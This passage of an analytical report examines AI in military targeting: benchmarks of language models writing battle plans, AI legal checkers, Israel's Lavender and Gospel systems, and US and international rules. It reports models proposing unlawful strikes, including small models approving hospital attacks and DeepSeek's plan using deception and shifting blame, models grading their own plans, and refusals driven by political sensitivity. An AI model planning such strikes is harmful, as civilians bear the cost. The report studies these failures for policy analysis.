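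Drinkall then estimated how much civilian harm the models tolerated. American forces have used expected civilian deaths to decide who must approve a strike. In Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike expected to kill 35 civilians reportedly went as high as the secretary of defense for approval. Drinkall assigned each strike on a dual-use or civilian target a similar estimate, using the average death toll of three of the deadliest comparable attacks from 2015 to 2024. The estimate was 10 deaths for a power facility and 210 for a hospital.

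The average "tolerated harm" value of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The share of turns with a civilian strike rose from 2.5 to 25.3 percent, so a test of only the opening move would have missed most of the problem. The name "tolerated harm" is slightly misleading because the published menu contains no casualty figures. The models shifted towards types of targets where attacks tend to kill more people, but they did not knowingly accept a higher number of deaths.

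A fixed menu of options also cannot test much of what the law requires. A model could choose to strike a power facility, but it could not choose a smaller bomb, warn the staff or cut only the line to the radar. The results therefore do not distinguish a careful strike from a reckless one. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### Plans for 136 real battles

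In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and had them write their own plans. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries and places. Military law experts turned the legal principles into checklists, which other models used to score each plan. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's plans respected, excluding scenarios it refused. A separate score shows how many constraints the model mentioned.

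| Model | Scenarios refused | Constraints mentioned | Constraints respected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 28.7% | 35.0% |
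| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

Even 92 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because one plan may face several constraints. If a plan faces four and the model's failures are independent, the chance that it respects all four is only about 72 percent:

0.92⁴ ≈ 0.72

Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27 percent, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 percent and restricted weapons 11 percent. The large commercial models made most of their mistakes in close cases, for example by misjudging proportionality when a plan had several objectives. The three smallest models often approved direct strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them.

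Li and colleagues conclude that models produce unlawful plans mainly because they fail to identify the legal constraints that apply. Their evidence is that models that mentioned more constraints also complied with more of them. But larger models are better at most tasks, so both scores would probably rise with model size whatever caused the violations. The researchers could settle the question by counting how many unlawful plans mentioned the constraint they broke.

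The one full answer they published suggests that noticing is often not enough. In a scenario based on the 2008 battle of N'Djamena, the capital of Chad, rebels hold a six-storey building that shares a courtyard with a maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people. DeepSeek's plan discussed distinction, proportionality and precautions, and banned tank fire at the building because it might collapse onto the hospital. The plan also used false radio messages to set the rebels against one another. Its "best case" was a vehicle full of fuel and ammunition blowing up in the courtyard. DeepSeek wrote that if the rebels' fighting damaged the buildings, "the legal and moral responsibility rests with them".

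### Compression, missing facts and reasoning

Armed forces may want models that run on a vehicle or a laptop without a connection to a data centre. Engineers can compress a model by storing its internal numbers less precisely. Plans from Llama 3.2 3B respected 31 percent of constraints at 16 bits per number, 19 percent at 8 bits and 7.5 percent at 4 bits. The plans' tactical quality also fell, but by a smaller proportion. The other two small models showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues didn't compress the large models, so these results are more relevant to portable devices at the front than to systems at a headquarters.

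They also removed sentences from the scenarios but reported only how this affected tactical quality. Claude's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 with the full text to 0.74 with 40 percent of the sentences removed and 0.52 with 60 percent removed. Contradictory reports lowered the score more, to 0.48 when they replaced 40 percent of the information.

When a scenario no longer included the terrain or the distance to civilians, the models often just compared troop numbers, without asking for the missing facts or becoming more cautious. The law requires an attacker who doesn't know whether civilians are nearby to do what is feasible to find out. The models' compliance therefore probably fell as well, but nobody has measured by how much.

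Letting models reason before they answered raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five of the nine that had a reasoning mode. Claude's compliance rose from 92 to 94.5 percent, which removed almost a third of its violations. According to Li and colleagues, models that reasoned first more often wrote out legal checks before they recommended a strike. They suggest that staff could get a similar benefit with little effort by telling a model to list three legal constraints before it proposes a plan. That is worth trying, but they do not report testing it.

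### Refusing a request and complying with the law

Much of the earlier testing measured refusals. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes experiments in which eight models received 322 requests for help with openly unlawful acts, such as targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the requests, and the best refused more than 98 percent.

Such a test shows whether a model would help a commander who wants to bomb a hospital, but not whether it would propose bombing one when a commander asks for something lawful, such as reopening a road. Training a model to reject bad requests doesn't address the second case, because nothing is wrong with the request.

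In Li and colleagues' figures for the nine models, refusal and compliance have a correlation of about 0.7, because the three smallest models refused least and complied least. That correlation is too high to call the two "completely decoupled", as Li and colleagues do, though their claim holds up better among the large models. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude but complied slightly less when it did answer.

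The models' refusals are better evidence for the claim. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. This suggests that the refusals depended more on political sensitivity than on the law. It also suggests that the models could recognise some of the conflicts without the names. If so, they may also have remembered what happened.

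Refusals also complicate the ranking. If every scenario had exactly one constraint, GPT-5.4 Pro would have produced a lawful plan in 72 percent of the 136 scenarios and an unlawful one in 9 percent, compared with 79 and 17 percent for DeepSeek. On these figures, a command that can easily do without an answer should prefer GPT-5.4 Pro. Johns and colleagues count any refusal as a failure because it leaves an officer without help on a lawful question, but no model in their test refused more than 9 of the 519 questions.

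### Models that grade models

Three models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, decided by majority vote whether each plan in WARBENCH was lawful. All three were among the nine models tested, so each helped grade its own plans, and they ranked first, second and fourth. A model may favour answers that resemble its own, and Li and colleagues don't report scores that exclude self-grading.

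The prompts may also have made the models look better than they would in use. The published example asks for a plan that explicitly addresses humanitarian law and proportionality in view of the hospital courtyard, which leaves the model less to identify on its own. A busy staff officer might only ask how to reopen the road, and small changes in wording can alter a model's answers considerably.

Like Drinkall's study, WARBENCH does not compare models with humans. If officers respected 80 percent of the constraints under the same conditions, a model that respected 92 percent would be an improvement. Developers have since replaced the leading models in WARBENCH too, and no comparable legal test of their successors appears to have been published.

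### Models as legal checkers

Models could make attacks more lawful by checking plans that people have written. The simplest check compares a target's coordinates with a list of hospitals and schools, which ordinary software can do. A language model could also find sites missing from the list. If a field report mentions that doctors have moved their patients into a hotel, a model that reads every report could flag the hotel before anyone updates the list.

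A second model can also check the first. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a prototype for guarding a checkpoint, in which one model drafts actions and another compares them with written rules of engagement. One rule requires troops to identify unknown vehicles before escalating, and another limits them to observing and reporting if civilians may be present. A model can check a plan against such rules fairly directly, but none of the ten rules requires judging whether civilian harm would be excessive, which a checker would do least reliably.

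The best evidence on how well such checkers work comes from WARBENCH's test of its own graders. Human experts had already assessed 27 plans, and five models then judged the same plans, first with the experts' checklist and then without it. The reported percentages imply that 13 of the plans were lawful and 14 were not.

| | With the checklist | Without the checklist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations missed, out of 14 | 1 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
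| False alarms, out of 13 lawful plans | 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 |

Suppose a command has 1,000 strike files, ten of them unlawful. At the models' average rates, a model with the checklist would catch about eight of the ten and wrongly flag about 60 lawful files. Without the checklist, it would catch about six and wrongly flag about 200. Lawyers would therefore have about 70 flagged files to review with the checklist and more than 200 without it.

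These estimates are rough because the sample is so small. Claude raised no false alarms with the checklist, but a checker that wrongly flags 20 percent of lawful plans would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 13 of them without a mistake:

0.8¹³ ≈ 0.05

Each WARBENCH scenario took three to five hours of fact-checking and expert annotation to prepare. A command could not do that for a thousand targets in a day, so a practical checker would need a general checklist that works on target files nobody has fact-checked or annotated.

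Staff would probably learn more by asking a model for every fact in the file that could make a strike unlawful, with the source of each, than by asking for the strike's legal justification.

A convincing trial would give two groups of planners and military lawyers the same strike files, some of which mention a protected site only in an annex. Only one group would have a model to check the files. Independent lawyers would then count the unlawful strikes each group approved and the lawful ones it rejected. The files should include close cases like the power station. The independent lawyers may disagree about whether those strikes are lawful, so there they would judge whether each group had found the relevant facts. Because the experts disagree, Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would similarly judge armed forces by the process they follow before an attack and by how they investigate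 civilian harm afterwards. The trial should also let the group with the model decide how to use any time it saves, since it may use that time to approve more strikes.

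## How the laws of war could lose their hold

A legal test compares a model's plans with the rules as experts interpret them today, but norm erosion changes how people interpret the rules, even while the wording of the treaties stays the same.

### Erosion, violation and change in the law

A single unlawful or mistaken attack need not weaken the laws of war if the official response confirms that such attacks are wrong, as it did after two American strikes in Afghanistan. In 2015 a gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz for more than an hour and killed 42 people. Military investigators found that the strike team had mistaken the building for a Taliban target, and the Obama administration apologised. In 2021 a missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives, and the Pentagon responded with a new programme to reduce civilian harm, as the American investigative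 news organisation ProPublica recounted in March 2026.

Erosion also differs from a lawful change in the rules. States can amend a treaty, and custom changes when they openly act in a new way and accept it as law. A government can also loosen its rules of engagement without breaking the law, because those rules are often stricter than the law requires. When a norm erodes, nobody announces a new rule, but officers come to see a glance at a screen as enough to verify a target. Erosion can still lead to legal change, because custom may come to require less if armies cut their checks for long enough and no government objects.

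Four kinds of evidence would help to tell whether a norm is eroding.

| Evidence | Suggests erosion | Suggests that the norm is holding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted casualty levels | A command raises the limit for the same kind of target and keeps it there | The limit returns to its old level after an emergency |
| Investigations | Reports of civilian deaths lead to fewer reviews | Reviews continue and change later operations |
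| Official justifications | Officials defend thin checks as normal | Officials apologise, or deny the facts |
| Other states' reactions | Allies copy the practice or stay silent | Allies protest or withhold help |

A government that lies about bombing a school still accepts that bombing a school is wrong, so its denial does limited damage to the norm. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in a 1986 case about American actions against Nicaragua, finding that a state confirms a rule when it defends itself by appealing to an exception within that rule. But some defences stretch the rule, such as the claim that a 20-second check was all that anyone could feasibly do.

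### The reasonable commander

The main argument that AI will erode the laws of war runs as follows.

1. Lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time.
2. What seems reasonable depends partly on what competent commanders ordinarily do.
3. As commanders come to rely on models, acting on a model's output becomes what competent commanders ordinarily do.
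4. The legal standard therefore drifts towards whatever the models make easy, which may include less checking.

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, holds that the reasonable commander test still applies to targeting with algorithms, and it does not recommend a separate standard of "meaningful human control". The test protects commanders who acted sensibly on information that later proved wrong, but it does not specify how much information a reasonable commander would have asked for. If a model's summary identifies a house as a militant's home but omits that his brother's family moved in last week, a strike on the house looks reasonable in an army where commanders rely on summaries and careless in one where they watch recent drone video first.

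The weakest step is the inference that common practice is reasonable practice. Civil courts do not treat the two as the same. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade could lag behind in adopting new devices.

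Armed forces face much less of this outside pressure. Courts rarely hear cases about targeting, most of the files are secret, and officers largely learn what is reasonable from one another. Common practice therefore influences the standard more than it would in a shipping case.

Small steps can also hide a large change. Imagine an army that spends 60 minutes reviewing each target, where every year's officers consider 80 percent of the previous year's time sufficient. No single year brings a scandalous cut, but after ten years the review takes about six minutes:

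60 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 6.4

Language models could weaken the hold of the laws of war. Their fluent reasons can make an unchecked targeting file look careful. If developers give a model earlier approved files as examples, it may also treat the civilian harm in those files as normal, much as frequent nuclear threats in models' advice could make such threats seem ordinary. This normalization is plausible, but nobody has measured it in an armed force.

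### When better tools raise the standard

The strongest reply is that the law requires all feasible precautions, and better tools make more precautions feasible. The ICRC notes in its introduction to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, that the law also calls for decisions based on all the information from available sources. A commander who could have searched every report in a minute has little excuse for missing one. On this view, AI should raise the standard of care expected of armies, as radio did for tugs.

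In Israel's war in Gaza, officers sometimes attempted a check that software could make routine. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation, describes how they tried to trace the phones of everyone known to have lived in a building before the war. This could take more than an hour, and early in the war officers often lacked the time for their more careful methods. If a program could do the tracing in a minute, nobody could reasonably call it infeasible.

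Supporters of the drift argument can answer that armies will use the saved time to attack more targets, and then have no time to check any of them properly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of this but also gives the best legal response. The response is that feasible precautions depend on the circumstances, but an army that creates its own time pressure by choosing a faster method cannot use that pressure as an excuse. This reading of the law seems right, though whether it restrains anyone depends on who can insist on it.

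When a command compares its estimates of civilian harm with the deaths that follow, its officers learn which checks work, and the standard is likely to rise. It is likely to fall if superiors count targets but no one records the deaths.

Much also depends on how many civilian deaths the command permits. Suppose software perfectly counts the people in 100 homes of suspected fighters, and 50 of the homes contain no civilians while the other 50 contain 15 each. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would rule out 50 of the strikes. A limit of 20 would rule out none, and every file would include an accurate count showing that the strike was within the limit. The Cairo Review's *Gaza* similarly concludes about Israel that better intelligence can make mass casualties easier if commanders accept high death tolls.

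### Guilt spread across too many people

Norms also weaken if nobody expects punishment for breaking them. The worry about AI is that no one person will know enough to be guilty:

1. To convict someone of a war crime, a court generally has to show intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness.
2. When software helps to choose targets, the relevant knowledge is spread among the people who maintain the data, build the software, review its output and approve the strike.
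3. In some unlawful attacks, therefore, no individual will have had the knowledge that the crime requires.
4. If commanders can foresee this, the threat of punishment will deter them less.

The Belfer Center report calls this problem "opaque accountability". It adds that AI can act as a moral buffer between people and the results of their actions.

There is some evidence that knowledge gets lost in this way. In a December 2024 investigation of Israeli military intelligence, The Washington Post found that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. A former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew the difference. A commander relying on such reports would not know which findings came from software, and so which to distrust.

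The people who set the policy, however, usually know a great deal. An order that permits 20 civilian deaths per strike comes from an identifiable officer. Military commanders can also be guilty of crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about and failed to prevent. And a state is responsible for what its forces do even if no individual is guilty. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, similarly argues in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that the technology used in Gaza is a problem, but people decided how to use it.

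Command responsibility closes only part of the gap, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. If no subordinate had the knowledge the crime requires, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

A known error rate makes this even harder. Israel's Lavender system reportedly marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, with an error rate of about 10 percent. If both figures are right, it wrongly marked about 3,700 people. An officer who approves one name can honestly say that the man was probably a fighter, while a general who approves the whole system can predict thousands of mistakes without being able to name one victim. A legal test based on awareness of a substantial risk, like the one the UN mission applied to the school in Minab, would cover the general more easily than a test that requires knowledge about a particular attack.

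Software can also make responsibility clearer, because it can record what an officer saw, for how long, and what the officer did next. These records are better evidence than most human staffs leave. The gap in responsibility should shrink where a military keeps such logs and lets investigators read them. Human Rights Watch doubts that this will happen by itself, because classification and commercial licences keep much of the information from outsiders.

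### Approving a list

People are usually strongly reluctant to kill, and that reluctance leads some officers to question doubtful orders. An officer whose job is to approve rows in a list on a screen may stop thinking of each approval as a decision to kill someone. Fewer officers would then object, and an army would lose one of the ways it notices that its standards have slipped.

Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* quotes Israeli intelligence officers interviewed by the Guardian. One said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another, who had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, trusted the software more than a grieving soldier and said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

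The best objection, also found in that second remark, is that officers who have just lost friends may want revenge, and a less emotional process could protect civilians from their anger. Bomber crews and gunners were also killing people they could not see long before AI. And the Israeli military personnel in Shereshevsky's experiment were more reluctant to approve a strike on a machine's recommendation than on a colleague's, which is the opposite of what the moral-distance argument predicts.

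Some of the reporting from Gaza also shows officers who knew a lot about their targets and attacked anyway. Kingsley reports that in the most careful cases, they hacked a man's phone, listened to the people around him and worked out how many floors he had climbed. A soldier told the Post that photographs of people in their homes were used to identify Hamas members. Some of the people pictured may have been relatives, and commanders accepted that they would die too. A lack of information about the victims cannot explain such decisions.

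Moral distance is most likely to matter when a reviewer sees only a name and a score, has a quota to meet and never learns what the strike did. It should matter less if the file shows who else is in the building and the reviewer later sees the damage report. This argument has the weakest evidence of the three, mainly a few anonymous interviews.

### Lavender and Gospel

Critics most often cite Lavender and Gospel as proof that AI erodes the laws of war, but neither system is known to be a language model. According to the Post, Lavender scores how likely each person is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequent changes of address or phone number. Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms to suggest places to attack, such as tunnels and rocket launchers. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior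 officer adds it to the target bank.

Errors and policy choices can enter at different stages of targeting. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates the legal question of who may be attacked from the tasks of classifying a particular person and locating them. The table applies these stages to the accounts in the Times and the Post.

| Stage | What changed in the Gaza war | Part played by software |
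| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may be attacked | Commanders extended strikes to the lowest-ranking fighters, lookouts and money changers | None reported |
| Whether this person qualifies | Commanders cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender result from two pieces to one, and some units skipped it | Lavender supplied the name and score |
| Where the person is | Officers sometimes struck hours after last locating a target | Programs matched phones to home addresses |

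Delay in the last stage could kill bystanders even when the target had been correctly identified. In November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

Accounts differ on how thoroughly Lavender's targets were checked. Yuval Abraham, who first reported on Lavender, quoted a source who normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man (the passage appears in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza*, 2024). The Post found that vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Kingsley's sources said that practice varied by unit. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they heard him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, while three said their units required nothing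 beyond a Lavender listing. The 20-second review therefore seems to have happened in some units, but it was not universal.

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It has called Lavender simply a database and said that analysts must examine each target independently, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. It told the Post that its tools had reduced civilian harm and made targeting more accurate. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* casts doubt on whether Gospel is as sophisticated or autonomous as early reports suggested. But a simple database would have put civilians in no less danger if officers relied on it without checking it.

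Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the scholars Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who argue that the point of these targeting systems is "target expansion, not refinement." The same tools could do either job, so how the army used them is better evidence of their purpose. Five officers told the Times that their superiors encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a set number of targets each day. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes hasty reviews to pressure for numbers and tiredness as well as automation bias, which is excessive trust in a machine.

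### A simple formula for counting civilians

The clearest case of a standard moving towards what a tool made easy is the change in how Israeli officers judged who was inside a building, although neither Lavender nor Gospel was involved. Kingsley reports that in earlier campaigns officers commonly watched a building at length to find out. In this war they routinely used a formula instead. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents remained in each. Officers then assumed that the same share had stayed in every building in that sector.

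If 40 people lived in a building before the war and phone use in the sector fell by 75 percent, the formula gives 10 civilians:

40 × 0.25 = 10

The strike could go ahead under a limit of 20. But phone use also falls when the power fails, and families often gather in one place during a war, so the building might actually hold 60 people.

From November 2023, senior American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts that the formula produced badly wrong estimates. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance, but little changed for several weeks. The military rarely tried to count the dead after a strike, so officers could hardly tell how far off the formula was. With a convenient tool and little feedback on its errors, the command accepted a worse check than it had used before.

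The work may have been possible. The military announced on 2 November 2023 that Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets. Spending one hour per target tracing former residents' phones would have taken 12,000 hours, or 40 hours each for the roughly 300 soldiers whom the Post describes in the targeting centre. Many traces would have taken longer, those soldiers had other work, and not every target was a home. Even so, 40 hours each over almost four weeks suggests that commanders chose speed over checking, at least in part.

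### Did the software or the order come first?

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Israeli forces were still fighting Hamas inside Israel, the high command loosened its limits on civilian deaths. Its protocols had four levels of permitted civilian deaths per strike: none, up to five, up to 10 and up to 20. The order made the highest level the standard and let mid-ranking officers approve such strikes. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership believed Israel's existence was at stake.

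In 2014, before bombing the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, the Israeli military phoned two neighbours and then dropped a small warning projectile on the roof. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, it bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was there, killing him and 20 relatives, including a two-month-old baby. Israel had known who he was for years and did not need an algorithm to put him on a list. Between the two attacks, it had changed its policy on warnings and the number of deaths it would accept.

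The air force went through much of its researched target list within days, and the army then relied more on Gospel and similar tools to find new targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the software found 100 a day. At that rate it would have produced about 2,600 targets in the 26 days before the military's announcement, well short of 12,000. Either the software had become much faster, or many of the 12,000 came from existing lists.

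The software probably did not cause the order to attack tens of thousands of people, but it made the order practical and kept the bombing going. Israel had used these tools in its 2021 war, so its leaders knew in 2023 that they could find large numbers of low-ranking fighters. Such an order would make little sense for an army that finds 50 targets a year.

Three of the four kinds of evidence suggest that norms within the Israeli military eroded. First, the military raised its casualty limit. In November 2023 it halved the limit for low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat, but a year later the rules were still far looser than before the war. Second, reviews of strikes rarely counted civilian deaths. Third, the military defended its conduct partly by saying that the conditions in Gaza affected its "ability to take feasible precautions". This defence has some merit, because Hamas's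 tunnels and its use of civilian buildings make precautions harder. But it stretches the meaning of "feasible" in a way that other armies could copy.

The reactions of other states are less clear. American officers complained about the civilian estimates, and South Africa brought a genocide case that raises the role of software in targeting. Neither reaction suggests that other states quietly accepted a new standard, but the United States kept supplying the bombs.

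### Fewer lawyers and advisers in Washington

The American changes were political, and AI had little visible part in starting them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority in early 2025. A month after taking office, he fired the military's top lawyers, whom he has called "roadblocks". Current and former officials told ProPublica that the administration had also lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and widened the categories of targets.

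The programme that grew out of the Kabul strike had about 200 staff. They helped commands map where civilians were, keep lists of places forces must not strike, and learn from mistakes. Former personnel say about 90 percent of the programme is gone. Central Command later refilled "a handful" of the posts it had lost, to help with the Iran war.

These cuts alone do not break the law, since no treaty requires a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's hub near the Pentagon. Critics of the programme argued that targeting procedures already protected civilians and that more oversight could make commanders too slow. But cutting the staff leaves a command able to check less. If an army cannot excuse poor verification by citing a rush it created, it should not be able to cite a shortage of advisers it created either.

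Evidence of actual erosion is thinner for the United States than for Israel, partly because no comparable American order on civilian deaths has become public. The American campaign in Somalia has become much more active, but strike and death counts don't show whether commanders accepted more civilian deaths in each attack. ProPublica reports that strikes there rose from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term. Reported deaths, which include fighters, rose from 189 to as many as 359, so deaths per strike fell from 9 to about 3.

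Official reactions give more reason for concern. The government apologised after Kunduz and Kabul, but after Minab the president first blamed Iran, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation. During their confirmation, however, several of Trump's nominees, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the aim of reducing civilian harm. Officials still speak as if the norm applies, so Congress and later administrations can hold them to what they have said.

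Zhang later reported that the Pentagon was using AI in place of some of the staff it had lost in the cuts. That could work for narrow jobs, such as comparing a target list with a map of schools, but AI cannot replace an adviser whose job includes telling a general to wait.

AI may also make the political choices harder to reverse. A later administration could rehire 200 people within a year or two. It would have more trouble persuading commanders to slow down once they had built their war plans around 1,000 targets on the first day.

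## Limits set by states and by the companies that supply the models

In Gaza and in Washington, leaders ordered looser rules, and software made those rules easier to act on. Written limits could make such orders harder to give. The table shows the main limits, whether each covers software that recommends strikes but does not carry them out, and the risk each could reduce most.

| Limit | Legal force | Covers software that only recommends? | Risk it could reduce |
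| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Pentagon policy | Mostly no | Warfighting error |
| Legal review of new weapons under Article 36 | Treaty duty for parties to Additional Protocol I | Disputed | Warfighting error |
| 2023 Political Declaration on military AI | None | Yes | Warfighting error |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | None yet | No | Norm erosion |
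| Statements on human control of nuclear weapons | None | Only in some versions | Warfighting error, such as an unintended launch |
| Suppliers' terms of use | Contract | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |

### Directive 3000.09 and software that never fires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets by itself once activated. An autonomous weapon is also "operator-supervised" if a person watches it and can stop it.

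The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* does not ban any of these, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to an official Department of War summary, a weapon must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

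Two systems could lead to a strike on a warehouse by a port. One is a drone that circles the harbour, recognises missile lorries and attacks them unaided. The other is a language model that searches old reports, puts the warehouse on a list of 1,000 targets and drafts the case for bombing it, which an officer approves in 72 seconds. The directive requires senior approval before development of the drone begins, but not for the model, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The model may still influence far more strikes than the drone.

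The Pentagon could treat the model as part of a weapon if engineers integrated it closely enough with a launcher. The directive's testing rules would then apply, because it counts suggesting and ranking targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. But semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review as long as a person selects the target.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, including its software, as a weapon system. This would close the gap, but the definition needs a limit, or it would also cover an office chatbot that corrects the grammar in an analyst's strike file. One workable limit would be to include only software that nominates targets, ranks them or supplies facts about them.

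The directive is also about to change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, worried that a rapid rewrite would shorten testing or limit human judgement. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for modest changes to the directive's definitions.

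A directive is easier to set aside than a law. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, which in principle include much of Directive 3000.09. The department also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

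Congress could write the rule into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill in June that would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill goes further than the directive by covering the planning of attacks. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgement, which would cover the model that drafts the warehouse file. But the bill does not define "appropriate", so a 72-second approval might meet the requirement. The bill would also make the Pentagon share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. It had yet to reach the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

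### Does a summary need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software needs a weapons review. Some argue that it does, because software that changes how an army picks its targets changes the army's method of warfare. Others argue that maps and spreadsheets also inform attacks and do not undergo weapons reviews.

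The case for including language models in weapons reviews seems stronger for a tool built to nominate targets than for a general chatbot. But inclusion would achieve less than its supporters might hope, because reviewers ask whether the law forbids a weapon's use, and no rule forbids summarising reports. Reviews would be useful mainly for the conditions that reviewers attach, such as a requirement to show the date and origin of every claim. Reviewers would also struggle to keep up with the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models, since a review lasting several months could finish after the model had been replaced.

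The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI in general, including decision support, so it avoids the problem of definition. The United States launched it, and 58 states, not including China or Russia, had endorsed it by November 2024. They agreed to test systems for as long as the systems are in use and to train users to resist automation bias. Those measures address the right weaknesses, but the declaration is not binding and nobody inspects compliance. The American strategy of January 2026 doesn't mention it.

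### The UN talks and the Red Cross position

Government experts have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. Such weapons still have no agreed international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The discussions concern weapons that engage targets without human intervention, so they do not cover a model that only makes recommendations.

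The Geneva group on autonomous weapons had a mandate that ran up to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but three, including Russia, voted against. That month, the General Assembly also opened a separate discussion of military AI as a whole, which can cover decision support but has produced no binding rules.

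Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the kinds of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which they are used, and would require effective human supervision. For decision-support systems, the ICRC relies on existing law and mainly demands that people make the legal judgements themselves.

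A treaty could slow the erosion of norms even if some military powers stayed out, because other states could cite it as an agreed standard when they objected to conduct it covers. But a government could comply fully with a ban on autonomous weapons and still let its officers approve a model's target list at a glance. Even allies do not share a formula for human involvement, and The Cove counts three in use among Australia's coalition partners.

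### Control of the nuclear decision

The United States, Britain, France and China have all stated that people will control the use of nuclear weapons, but the commitments differ in scope. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a person involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed only that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

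Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a report of incoming missiles. A model has summarized the warning data in a paragraph but left out that two of the three alerts came from the same faulty sensor. The president alone decides to launch, so the promise in the Biden-Xi statement is kept, but the launch is still a miscalculation. The American wording does cover the summary, though it would allow a model to draft it with a person involved.

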